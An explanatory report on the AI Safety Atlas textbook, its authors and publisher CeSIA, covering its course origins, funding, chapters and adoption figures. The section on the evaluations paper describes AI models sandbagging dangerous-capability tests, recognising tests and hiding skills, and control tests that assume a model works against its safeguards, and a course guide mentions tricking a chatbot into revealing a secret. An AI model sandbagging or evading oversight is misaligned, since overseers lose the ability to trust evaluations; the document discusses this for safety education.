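# Markov Grey, CeSIA and the AI Safety Atlas in French AI safety education

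## French AI safety courses before the textbook, and the founding of CeSIA

The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook on AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its primary author writes under the name Markov Grey. According to *AI Safety Atlas*, the project's 2025 page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Grey earlier wrote scripts for the YouTube channel Rational Animations and explanatory articles for AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, a Paris non-profit founded in 2024, publishes the book. CeSIA teaches, does technical research and campaigns for binding rules on AI, including international "red lines" that would prohibit certain AI uses or behaviours outright. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is the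 book's second author.

Both the book and its publisher grew out of courses that a small French association began to run in 2022.

### EffiSciences and the Turing Seminar

EffiSciences is a non-profit that tries to direct scientific research towards what it considers the century's most pressing problems. It started in January 2022 and by mid-2023 had four employees and about 20 volunteers, who worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Segerie headed the AI safety unit, which focused on field-building, meaning that it recruited and trained people for research or policy work rather than doing that work itself. The unit's members thought that France had many strong students who had never heard the case for worrying about advanced AI. AI ethics already had a place in French universities, and they hoped AI safety would gain one too, so that students would not have to choose between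 the subject and an academic career.

They tried a number of formats in the first year. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* (2023), reported the results, failures included:

| Format | Events | People | What followed, by the organisers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamp | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |
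| One-day training | 3 | 45 | no figure |
| Educational hackathons | 2 | about 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | several | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Self-study groups | 4 groups | 20 | "did not work well" |

The Turing Seminar (in full, "Turing Seminar – An introduction to AGI Safety") is a university course that Segerie modelled loosely on AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a course from the British organisation BlueDot Impact that many local groups have copied. AISF participants read papers and blog posts each week, then discuss them in small groups led by a facilitator, who is often not a specialist. Segerie turned this into ten two-hour sessions with about a thousand slides. The course began with what current AI could do, moved on to threat models (accounts of how AI might cause harm) and ended with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.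 The students came from ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions, and particularly from the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning at Paris-Saclay that trains many French AI researchers.

The course is accredited, which its teachers have emphasized, but their statements differ on how much of a first it was. CeSIA announced it as the first and only accredited AI safety course in France, and added "and in the European Union?" in a footnote. Segerie (2026), in *CV Segerie 2026*, claims without hedging that it was the first such course in the EU on general-purpose AI. A short biography on Segerie's website describes it as "one of the only" such courses. The claim about France is safer to repeat than the one about the EU.

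Dana and colleagues wrote that the seminar had not been a very efficient way to recruit people, partly because many of the best students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. They kept it because it showed that topics such as interpretability were mature enough for a university syllabus, and because it gave the association standing with the universities. Enrolment grew to around 100 master's students the following year. A later entry in CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a list of programmes that have used the Atlas, describes a shorter format of seven two-hour sessions and a project.

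### ML4Good

The bootcamp did much better by the organisers' measure. ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good) took 16 to 20 people and two teachers to a rented lodge in the countryside for ten days. For the first part, participants programmed for about seven hours a day. They started with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and worked up to building from scratch a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. In the evenings they heard talks by researchers and summaries of the AISF readings. They spent the last days on reading and small projects.

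Dana and colleagues modelled the camps on MLAB, a longer and more expensive bootcamp in Berkeley, but deliberately made them shorter. They thought most of the value came from getting people started and persuading them that they could do useful work within two years, and less from how much machine learning they learned. The first two camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000 in total, or twice as much as the camps per highly involved person.

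"Highly involved" is a loose category, though. The organisers counted anyone who was training further, writing blog posts, facilitating a course, doing an internship or working on policy. They tried to correct for this by estimating how much full-time work each programme had added that would not have happened otherwise, and arrived at 7.4 full-time equivalents for the two camps. That figure still depends on their own guess about what 36 people would have done without the camps. The guess is harder to trust because they also told other organisers that impact comes from a very small number of people, who can be recognised in advance as exceptionally bright or motivated. If so, some of those people would probably have found their way into the field anyway.

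ML4Good spread quickly. Alumni of the first camp ran one in Switzerland, and a camp in Germany followed. The EU's Erasmus+ programme paid for some camps. By 2025 there had also been camps in the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, according to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025), and camps in Canada and Asia came later. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the organisation was running 12 camps that year at an average of about €30,000 each, or about €1,500 per participant. A typical round drew 130 to 150 applications. The staff interviewed about 40 applicants and took 20, giving more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background. They had also begun to seek people already in work as well as students, because they are easier to place in jobs and can contribute sooner, which mattered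 to a board that believed time was short.

The format has since changed. The camps that ML4Good (2026) advertised for summer and autumn 2026 last eight days and come in two tracks, one technical and one for governance and strategy. Tuition, food and lodging are free.

According to the latest totals from Segerie, the founder, the programme has been replicated more than 20 times and 98% of participants would recommend it. Segerie doesn't give the number of respondents behind the second figure, but participants commit to filling in surveys afterwards, so it may well cover most of them. It measures whether people liked the camp. One participant's review, *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, is also positive, but names three things to improve, the first being the preparatory tasks, which were too broad and which too few people finished. Segerie also makes a much stronger claim, that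 "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty camps of 20 people make 400 participants, so even 200 career changes would mean half of them, unless many came through CeSIA's other activities or there have been far more than 20 camps.

### The case for a textbook

The failed self-study groups in the table had been left to organise themselves, and those that worked remotely soon stopped meeting. In June 2023, Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups needed, among other things, a minimum amount of reading each week. The unit was already writing a textbook by then, partly so that groups at other universities could teach the course.

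Segerie and Markov Grey made the full argument for it in 2024, in a funding request on Manifund. Both had facilitated AISF groups, and they objected to the format of nearly every AI safety course, a syllabus made of links. They wrote that one link leads to more reading than the linked post itself. A blog post for insiders assumes background that newcomers lack, so they follow its links to other posts, which assume other background. The listed reading times do not allow for this. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists 80 to 95 minutes of reading for each of the first three weeks of the course. Students told Segerie and Grey that such estimates were far too low.

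Vocabulary was another obstacle. A student might meet "reward hacking" (a system earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted) in one text and "specification gaming", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" in the next three, with no word on whether these were the same thing. Because the field draws on philosophy, economics, mathematics and cognitive science, the same idea also turns up in several formulations. Even people who wrote explanations for a living got lost. In a forum comment about AI Safety Info's answers, markov, as Markov Grey signs there, admitted to not knowing whether "polysemanticity" and "superposition" differed in any major way. (They do. The first is the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and the second is a proposed explanation, that a network stores more features than it has neurons.)

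The general argument comes from a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter on research debt, the effort that every newcomer must spend because earlier work was never explained well. The remedy is distillation, which means rewriting scattered research as a clear, connected explanation. If a chapter takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader one hour, it has saved as much time as it took by the hundredth reader. Segerie and Markov Grey argued that researchers seldom do this work because it earns less prestige and fewer citations than new results.

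Markov Grey had started summarizing AI safety material before there was any project. During their first AISF cohort, in 2022, they wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the syllabus, for themselves and for anyone who could not keep up. The document passed informally from group to group, and both facilitators and students told Grey that it helped. Grey describes it as one of the sparks for the book. A few months later, Reynolds wrote a separate set of summaries of the same course, which illustrates the problem of people repeating work because nobody had done it for them.

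Markov Grey was a distillation fellow at AI Safety Info. According to AI Safety Info, the paid three-month fellowship was for up to five writers, who would work with the video maker Rob Miles to condense material from across the field into short answers. In October 2023 they began to publish longer chapters on the forum LessWrong, several of them by Segerie, under the title *AI Safety 101* (markov, 2023). The topics were close to those of BlueDot's *AI Alignment (2023)*, including reward misspecification, breaking tasks down so that people can supervise AI systems, and debate. The overlap was deliberate, in the hope that AISF groups could use the text within their existing schedule.

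The summaries also shaped the plan for the book. Each chapter would have a one-page summary and each section a one-paragraph summary, with proofs and code in appendices, so that readers with little time could still follow the course.

The request includes evidence of high dropout. Markov Grey, who had been in five AISF cohorts as a participant and facilitator, reported that groups started with 10 to 12 people, half had usually left by the fourth week, and often only two or three still came regularly at the end, a loss of 70 to 83%. The most common complaints were about the pace and the reading times.

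There is no reason to doubt that these groups shrank, but it is less clear that the links were to blame. The figures are one person's recollection of what tended to happen, without a count for each cohort, and no comparison group worked through the same material from a single text. People also leave courses because they are busy, because nobody is grading them or because they decide the subject is not for them, and a textbook would not change that. The complaints about pace do point to the reading, but they would fit a syllabus that was too long just as well as one that was poorly connected. The observation also appears in an application for funding to write the textbook. The other observation, that students who could choose between the list of links and one organised text overwhelmingly chose the text, is better evidence for the book, though it shows what students prefer and not whether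 they stay or learn more.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States had already written an English-language textbook. Segerie and Markov Grey said that Hendrycks wrote for readers of any background and gave the risks from a single AI system one chapter, with little on proposed solutions, while they wanted to prepare people for research. Ryan Kidd, who later funded their book, agreed that the two served different purposes. He also thought BlueDot's courses were great, but saw no reason why BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety "should be the only players in this space".

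### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

While the chapters were being written, the AI safety unit became a separate organisation, CeSIA. Its announcement in late 2024 dates the founding to March of that year, but its earlier Manifund funding page gives May and names EffiSciences as the founder. The sources may define the founding differently, because CeSIA had no legal existence apart from EffiSciences for some time. Florent Berthet, its head of operations, told a prospective donor to give to EffiSciences until CeSIA could register separately.

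The two pages also describe the new centre's mission differently. In the announcement, it is "to reduce AI risks through education and information" about the risks and their solutions. On the funding page, it is "to shape public and policy discussions around AI safety", and education is the last of four means, after policy outreach, public awareness and technical research. That page lists the textbook alongside university courses, bootcamps, online programmes and mentoring. The twelve-month budget included money for research grants, internships, talks and workshops, but none for the book, which had separate fundraising.

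Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked on the funding page whether advocacy, research and field-building were too many different things for such a small, new organisation. Berthet partly agreed, and said that CeSIA might have to drop some of them once it knew which worked best. After two years of practice, he was most confident about field-building, which also supplied the volunteers for everything else.

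By the time of the announcement, CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers. It presented the bootcamps as the beginning of its own work, although they had started two years before it did. It was already handing them over to ML4Good, which was to become a separate organisation with Nia Gardner as executive director and a target of ten camps a year. That left CeSIA with the Turing Seminar and an unfinished textbook as its main teaching projects.

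## How the AI Safety Atlas was written and funded

Segerie and Markov Grey worked on the textbook for seven or eight months before anyone funded it. When they applied for funding on Manifund in 2024, they thought it was about half finished and would take another six months. By early 2025 they had put a version of all nine chapters, totaling more than 600 pages, online under a new name, the *AI Safety Atlas*.

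### Authors and advisers

In its 2025 request on Manifund, the team described Grey as primary author and project developer. Grey did research and writing, built the website, made videos, and was the only person working on the book full time. Grey was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Equilibria Network. Segerie led organisation and scientific direction. Jeanne Salle, who had taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, were contributing authors. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, advised the project and had offered to proofread the whole book. Fabien Roger, a former Redwood Research employee who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, was the scientific adviser.

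Segerie contributed more to the early drafts than these titles suggest. Of the six drafts that markov collected on LessWrong from October 2023, Segerie posted four alone, on safety strategies, task decomposition, debate and adversarial training. Grey posted the one on reward misspecification, and both signed the one on capabilities.

The most recent dated source for Grey's position seems to be the title page of the risks chapter, dated September 23, 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists CeSIA as the affiliation of both. Segerie's 2026 CV still lists the posts of scientific director and Atlas co-author.

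### The nine chapters

The Atlas website sets out the book in this order:

| Chapter | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | Why AI systems may keep getting more capable and more general, how fast, and what experts expect |
| 2. Risks | Misuse by people, systems with the wrong goals, and harm to society as a whole |
| 3. Strategies | An overview of proposed responses to each kind of risk |
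| 4. Governance | Company policies, national laws and international agreements, including control of chips and data |
| 5. Evaluations | Tests of what AI systems can do, what they tend to do and whether safeguards hold |
| 6. Specification | Why it is hard to tell a system what people want, and methods that learn it from examples or feedback |
| 7. Generalization | How a system can learn a different goal from the intended one, and might hide it |
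| 8. Scalable oversight | How people could supervise systems on tasks too hard for them to judge directly |
| 9. Interpretability | How to find out what happens inside a neural network |

The original plan had ten chapters. The one missing from the book is on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to be an agent and to decide rationally. The team also moved evaluations and governance from the planned end of the book to the middle. It now uses evaluations to lead into the technical half, because a test result can trigger a policy decision as well as a technical safeguard.

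The new order matters because many people leave these courses early. The team had described the technical chapters as the core of the book, for students who wanted to go into research. Someone who drops out after four chapters now learns about risks and regulation but reads almost nothing about how to build a safer system beyond the overview in chapter 3.

### How the team produces the text

The authors wrote in Google Docs, where reviewers could comment line by line, and exported the chapters to the website. Markov told their first funder, Ryan Kidd, that this made it easy to add new papers and corrections. The team later began automating the conversion and producing a LaTeX version for print. Comments on early drafts led to changes. After one reader's feedback, Markov promised to explain the terms "loss" and "weights", which a newcomer to machine learning would not know.

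A few parts of the website don't need manual updates. Embedded charts from Metaculus, a forecasting site, show current predictions of when various AI milestones will arrive, and definitions from AI Safety Info appear when a reader hovers over a technical term. Most chapters also have facilitation guides with discussion questions. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the book was in development, wrote on Manifund that the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting" in preparing the class. CeSIA offers the guides, the open-source text and certificates for participants to anyone who wants to start a course.

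By 2025 the authors could no longer keep up with new research by reading it themselves. They started to build what they called an AI-augmented distillation pipeline, software that processes hundreds of research papers, blog posts, podcast transcripts, think-tank reports and course materials at once. At the time they described it, they had used it only for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. As evidence that it helped, they quoted a student who liked the number of real-life examples and citations. Students also rated the newer chapters higher, but the authors had more practice by then, so the software may not be the reason.

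CeSIA's *Impact*, a later page on the project site, counts more than 650 academic sources across the nine chapters.

### The evaluations paper

The two chapters that benefited from the software are also the two the authors released as research papers in 2025. The authors had wanted from the start to produce something other researchers could cite.

The evaluations chapter came out in May. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to compare models, cannot establish that a model is safe. A benchmark score, measured under one set of conditions, doesn't show how much better the model would do with more tools or further training, or how it will behave once people use it. Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in late 2024, the best models solved under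 2% of it. The mathematician Terence Tao expected it to remain difficult for several years, but OpenAI's o3 reached 25.2% a few months later.

Grey and Segerie therefore want testers to measure capabilities, propensities and control separately. To measure a dangerous capability, testers push the model as far as they can, for example with extra tools, fine-tuning or many attempts at a task. Propensity is what the model tends to do by default. To evaluate control, testers assume that the model is actively working against its safeguards and check whether they still hold. For instance, a model might be very good at lying but hardly ever do it. A capability test would then reveal a danger that a propensity test would miss, and a control test would show whether the developers would catch the model if it lied.

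The main weakness of all such tests is that they can show a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. If a model does nothing dangerous in a test, the testers may not have found the right prompt. The model might also be "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose. Researchers have shown that models can be made to do this on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their normal scores on other tests. A model that can recognise a test and can also deceive could hide other skills, even if neither ability looks alarming by itself.

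Grey and Segerie favour company policies that require a model to pass certain tests before development continues. But if tests can't prove that a capability is absent, a pass is weak grounds for going ahead. They acknowledge this limitation and call for better methods and independent assessment, but they don't say how much confidence a pass should give.

*Safety by Measurement* is subtitled a systematic literature review, but it has no section on how studies were searched for or which were excluded, as such reviews usually do. It reads better as a textbook chapter that sorts out confusing material, which is what it was written to be. In a forum announcement, *[Paper] Safety by Measurement*, Grey's example of such material was the difference between truth, honesty, hallucination, deception and scheming. Other papers have begun to cite it, including *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on how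 much AI adds to people's ability to do harm, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), on measuring propensities.

### The risks paper

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause and by severity. They start from the claim that dangerous abilities come from the same progress as useful ones. For example, a system that writes better code may also be able to write code that copies itself to other computers.

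The AI Safety Atlas defines the causes of risk by who or what is mainly responsible, because this helps show where to intervene. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, such as making a biological weapon. In misalignment, the system pursues something its developers did not want. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, without any one system or person behaving badly, and include mass unemployment, concentration of power and people relying more and more on machines to think for them. Competition between developers, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate make all of these risks worse. According to the Atlas, many risks have several causes. In a database of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many fit no single category.

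The severity scale runs from harm to individuals, through catastrophes from which humanity could recover, to existential risks, from which it could not. The argument for preventing existential risks in advance is that nobody could learn from the first mistake. Grey and Segerie note that people still disagree about how much attention these risks should get compared with present harms.

The middle of the scale is loosely defined. The authors call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people), but then write of risks that affect "millions to billions". One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, but only India and China have enough people for that to meet the threshold. They also don't say how badly someone must be affected to count, so losing a job and dying in a pandemic seem to count equally.

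### Does an hour of writing pay for itself?

The team based its case for funding on research debt, arguing that an explanation is worth writing if it saves readers more hours in total than it took to write.

The 2025 request on Manifund has enough figures to estimate whether updating a chapter saves more time than it takes. Updating one section takes at least 20 hours, including a literature review, new diagrams and links to other chapters. A chapter has three to five sections, so updating it takes at least 60 to 100 hours. The project had more than 400 students at the time. If each of them saved one hour, the update would save 400 hours, or four to nearly seven times the time it took.

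But the update saves a student an hour only if they would otherwise have done the reading, and many would have skipped it. With 400 students, the update breaks even if 15 to 25% of them would have done the reading, a share that is easy enough to reach for an early chapter but harder for a late one. Grey remembered AISF groups of 10 to 12 people ending with two or three. If the Atlas lost readers at the same rate, only 67 to 120 of the 400 would reach the last chapter, and the hours saved would roughly equal the hours spent on the update.

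That is probably too pessimistic, since most of the 400 were at ML4Good's residential camps or in accredited courses at ENS. The sum also leaves out the benefit to students who read the chapter but would have skipped a pile of links, because they learn something without saving any time.

But the calculation overstates the value of updates. The first version of a chapter replaced a list of links, while a revision replaces a chapter that already works, so it may save each reader only a few minutes. These numbers fall far short of the team's claim that every hour of work saves "hundreds of collective hours". Even a hundredfold return on one chapter would require 6,000 to 10,000 readers to save an hour each.

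Mistakes also multiply when other people teach from the material. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use material from the risks chapter in a bootcamp, watched a talk based on the chapter. He liked the talk overall but found that it left out important caveats about two biosecurity studies. In one, a language model had told students how to order a deadly pathogen, but its plans contained errors that would have made them fail. In the other, people had managed to order the 1918 flu virus in fragments, but an expert had advised them on how to get past the screening. People who rely on a summary usually miss such details, which they could find in the original papers.

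### Grants and budgets

Ryan Kidd, who had a budget to give away through Manifund, made the first grant. In an explanation on Manifund, Kidd doesn't state the amount but compares it with a $7,800 grant from the year before and says that the budget had since grown fivefold, which implies about $39,000.

Kidd thought the AI safety field should grow 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years, largely through student groups, and that those groups needed a ready-made curriculum. The book would be free and open-source, and several groups had already tried the drafts. Grey could not start full-time work without six months of confirmed funding. Even if the project then ran out of money, BlueDot or someone else could reuse the text.

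Kidd's doubts were mostly about the team and how the book would be maintained. Kidd did not know Grey or Corruble well and relied on Segerie's recommendation and the drafts. Kidd advised the authors to recruit more editors with experience in AI strategy and governance, and wondered whether the book should become a wiki. The book would need regular updates to stay useful, which meant long-term funding and a permanent home. For these reasons, and because other projects also needed money, Kidd gave only the minimum needed for the work to begin.

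Kidd also thought it fairly unlikely that Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, would support the book. It did, and the two grants together covered the first six months. CeSIA became the permanent home, and Martinet brought some of the governance experience. Long-term funding was harder to find. In early 2025 the team was again asking for money to keep one person employed, this time with four possible budgets:

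| Budget | Period | Text | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| €47,000 | 6 months | Update 4 chapters | At least 1 pilot video |
| €94,000 | 12 months | Update all 9, add one on cooperative AI | 4 or more videos, better discussion guides |
| €134,000 | 12 months | Also add one on cybersecurity | Chinese translation, one round of courses with paid facilitators |
| €183,000 | 12 months | Also add one on agent foundations | Two more translations, three rounds of courses, printed copies |

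The smaller budgets were mainly for Grey's position, with recurring costs of €6,900 a month. The second of these looks realistic, because at the team's minimum rates, updating nine chapters and making four videos would take 700 to 1,060 hours, and a full-time year has about 1,600. In the larger budgets, the team put a round of courses at €12,000, but five facilitators working five hours a week for ten weeks at €25 an hour, as the team described, would cost €6,250.

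The amount the request raised does not seem to be public. The project continued, and both papers came out later that year. The translations may not have come out, since the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, listed the Atlas as active in July 2026 but gave English as its only language.

### Other curricula and the problem of keeping up

The two obvious alternatives to the Atlas are Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Center for AI Safety, 2024), and BlueDot's courses. Much of Hendrycks's book is about general theories, such as game theory, safety engineering and complex systems, which it applies to AI developers, militaries and states as well as to AI systems. By the Atlas team's count, it covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection, while the Atlas has whole chapters on evaluations and interpretability. Hendrycks's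 book is probably better for readers who want to understand why companies race each other, and the Atlas for those who want to work on interpretability.

The Atlas authors had hoped that BlueDot would adopt their book for AISF, which was expecting 1,000 students a year. In 2025 they wrote about complementing BlueDot instead. BlueDot did use some of Segerie's writing in its interpretability curriculum. A single textbook would be a poorer fit now, because by 2026 BlueDot was advertising separate courses on AGI strategy and frontier AI governance (BlueDot Impact, *Sitemap*, 2026).

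The three approaches also differ in how easily they can be kept current. BlueDot can replace an old article with a new link in minutes, though students then have to connect the readings themselves. The Center for AI Safety chose "time-tested" frameworks, such as game theory, partly so that readers could adapt as AI changed. These frameworks date slowly, which suits a printed book like Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), produced with CRC Press. The Atlas explains current research in detail and in connected prose, so it has the most to revise and each revision takes longest.

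In their 2025 request, the authors called this a big risk: "Our content could become outdated faster than we can update it manually". Their solution was the AI-assisted pipeline. If that didn't work well enough, they would have to cover fewer topics or raise money for more writers. At 20 hours per section, one pass through all nine chapters takes 540 to 900 hours, or about four to seven months of one person's full-time work, with no time left for the website, videos or teaching materials.

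The evaluations chapter is already partly out of date. Its account of FrontierMath stops at o3's 25.2%, which newer models have far surpassed. This matters little to readers, since the higher scores support the chapter's argument that benchmarks quickly stop being useful.

The description of Anthropic's safety policy is a more serious problem. Grey and Segerie presented it as a set of gates that models must pass before development continues. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A student relying on the 2025 text would now misunderstand what the company has promised. There seems to be no dated public record of which chapters, if any, the team revised in 2026.

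## Who learns from the Atlas, and how well it works

Most of the readers CeSIA can count read the Atlas as part of a course. Typically, students read a chapter, join a discussion that a facilitator leads from a prepared guide, and then get a feedback form from the book's authors.

### From chapter to feedback form

Much of the book's early material came from the Turing Seminar, which now uses the book for teaching. The format on CeSIA's list of courses has seven sessions, too few for each of the nine chapters to have its own. On Manifund, Camille Berger, the former co-leader, praised the discussion guide for its "intriguing and entertaining questions" and wrote that Segerie asked students for feedback and changed the text in response.

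One such guide, *Week 5*, plans a 90-minute group discussion of the evaluations chapter. After introductions, the facilitator goes over feedback from the previous session and the goals for this one. Participants spend three minutes writing down questions about the reading and 12 minutes discussing them. For the next half hour, they vote on statements, for example that adversarial testing gives false confidence in safety measures, and discuss the ones they disagree on. Then they play an online game in which they try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret. At the end, each person names one thing to do before the next meeting, and the facilitator passes on the authors' request for comments on the next chapter.

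The plan has sample questions but no answers, so a facilitator who is not a specialist has to rely on the chapter.

Other courses use the book differently. At ML4Good's September 2025 camp in Singapore, the Atlas was the main book and participants had to read the first three chapters beforehand, according to one participant's *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*. At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, a student group ran a four-session *AI Safety Fellowship* in March and April 2026 with no homework. Participants read on site for 40 minutes, discussed the text and got a free dinner. The sessions covered specification, generalization and oversight, which is roughly three chapters.

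Few students in such short courses are likely to have read the whole Atlas, so the number of students on a course doesn't show how much of it they read. To award a certificate, CeSIA usually requires students to read the Atlas, attend 80% of the sessions and submit a project or equivalent work, but not to take an exam.

### Student numbers

The authors have published two sets of yearly figures, one in their early 2025 funding request and one on a later page about the project's impact:

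| Course | Manifund, early 2025 | CeSIA, later page |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 | 250 |
| ENS Ulm and Paris-Saclay | about 100 | about 100 |
| AI Safety Collab | about 80 | over 300 |
| University of British Columbia (UBC) | 30–50 | 30–50 |
| Total | 460–480 | about 700 |

AI Safety Collab is a mostly online course that the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) runs with local groups. On the later page, CeSIA combines these figures into about 150 students a year at universities and over 550 in other programmes. It also claims more than 1,000 students "directly reached", without saying over what period, and 7,300 independent readers a year.

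Some of these numbers overstate how many people took a course. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 people for its summer 2024 round, which matches the "about 80" in the first list, but only 60 attended at least one session. It reported that the programme, by then international, accepted 312 people for spring 2025 and placed 236 in groups. CeSIA's list of courses gives 236 for that round, while the impact page gives "300+". According to AI Safety Collab, only the technical track used the Atlas in the summer 2025 round, and the governance track used BlueDot's materials.

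The figure of 250 ML4Good participants a year was probably a forecast at first. Markov was already using it before the 2025 request, but in late 2024 CeSIA wrote that the camps had been replicated a dozen times. At 20 people per camp, that is about 240 participants in total since 2022. ML4Good planned 12 camps for 2025, so the figure may have become accurate later.

The figure of 7,300 readers is a projection from website analytics. CeSIA doesn't explain the method, but 7,300 is exactly 20 a day for a year. If the analysts multiplied daily visitors by 365, they counted repeat visitors once for each day they visited. The caption also includes "students", so the figure may overlap with the course numbers.

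According to the AI Safety Atlas home page, UBC is adding the material to its formal curriculum. But the courses list describes one UBC course as a seven-week reading group, and its organisers belong to a campus group, UBC AI Safety. ENS is therefore the only clear case of a university teaching the book for credit.

There seems to be no newer total for the Atlas. On its 2026 page for a *Better Futures Fellowship*, AI Safety Collab reports over 1,000 participants in 11 rounds of "various AI safety courses", but some of these used readings other than the Atlas. The fellowship teaches work from another institute, Forethought.

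### The claim of organic adoption

In the 2025 request, the team described adoption as "largely organic", saying that they had spent nothing on marketing and that course organisers were discovering the book and choosing it on merit. The lack of marketing is easy to believe, but most students in the team's own list took courses whose organisers had not discovered the book this way. Segerie founded ML4Good, and CeSIA offers the ENS courses. Together, these account for 350 (250 + 100) of the 460 to 480 students, or 73 to 76%.

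In the later list, the same 350 make up about half of the total of roughly 700. If AI Safety Collab is counted as 236 people instead of 300, their share is 55 to 57%. The numbers for ML4Good, ENS and UBC are the same in both lists, so all of the growth came from AI Safety Collab.

But ML4Good has its own organisation and staff, who could have replaced the book and were still using it in Singapore. That is some evidence that they find it useful, although they inherited it from a founder who had co-written it.

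AI Safety Collab was freer to choose its text, but it also had ties to the project. According to *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, the ENAIS board included Jonathan Claybrough, who was also on the board of EffiSciences. The *AI Safety Atlas* acknowledges Claybrough and Evander Hammer, who works with both ML4Good and AI Safety Collab. Hammer also advised AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a course that adapted the Atlas and added weekly coding exercises. Its director had been a facilitator for AI Safety Collab. These organisers could have chosen another text, and nothing suggests that anyone pressed them to use the Atlas, but they probably heard of it from people they knew.

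The Vancouver group is a better example of organic adoption. Its organiser, Josh Thorsteinson, also appears in the acknowledgements but has no other obvious connection with CeSIA. The group used the book again for a second course. The authors reported on Manifund that, even before the first grant, groups in Germany and Russia had started using the draft without their knowledge. A facilitator in Moscow wrote to thank them and called them "a lifesaver". More recent examples are the EPFL fellowship, whose event page recorded 16 attendees, and AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group*, which offered an eight-week course in Dubai for up to ten people.

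These groups are small, and others have chosen differently. In autumn 2025, TAISI, a group in Toronto, used a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum.

"Largely organic" was therefore wrong for the first list, in which 110 to 130 students took courses that CeSIA's founders had neither created nor taught. It is closer to the truth for the later list, in which about 270 to 350 students took such courses.

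CeSIA's list of courses also makes adoption look broader than it was. Of 33 entries, 15 are ML4Good camps and two are the ENS course. Several others, including those for Norway, London and Hungary, are local groups within AI Safety Collab. The list also includes the first ML4Good camp, from 2022, which probably took place before the textbook existed.

### Ratings, preferences and testimonials

The Atlas team asks students to rate individual sections and to give each chapter an overall rating, a clarity rating and a rating of how well they think they understood it. In early 2025, newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The team's target was 4.5 for understanding and for how likely students were to recommend the book. Students asked for more links between concepts, wider coverage and more diagrams.

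The team did not publish the number of responses or the score for each chapter. The old and new chapters may also have scored differently because different students rated them. The main new chapter, on evaluations, is the fifth, so in a course that follows the book's order, some of the less interested students will have left before rating it. Still, the team reported an average well below its own target and used the low scores to decide what to rewrite.

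The authors gave a much more favourable figure in the first funding request, writing that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. They did not give a sample size or explain how they had asked. At a single camp of 20 people, 90% would be 18. It is also unclear whether participants had read comparable parts of both or knew that one of their teachers had written the draft. It is believable that participants preferred one connected text to a list of links, but the figure can't show how strong or common that preference is.

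AIS Collab Germany came to a different conclusion. After its first two rounds, it advised organisers to use "stable, well-curated materials", such as BlueDot's, until "the custom textbook" was ready. This textbook was apparently the Atlas, then an unfinished draft that the programme was trying out. AI Safety Collab later adopted the Atlas, and *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) names it as the curriculum for the whole round. That decision is probably better evidence of quality than the 90% figure, because the organisers had used both sets of materials and had once recommended BlueDot's.

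The testimonials are less useful. Thirteen people commented on the 2025 funding request, nearly all in support. One had read the book several times, but three said they had read only part of it or not much. One of these three, the research engineer Maxime Riche, had read the evaluations chapter and called it a good, in-depth introduction. CeSIA quotes this praise on its impact page but omits the sentence limiting it to part of the book.

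Another quotation in the first request comes from an anonymous participant in a 2023 French ML4Good camp, who called the material great and looked forward to reading all of it. What seems to be a shortened version of the same remark is on the project's home page, credited to an "Independent Student". The change may just be an editing mistake, but it makes praise from a participant in a course that Segerie founded look like praise from an outsider.

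### Completion, learning and careers

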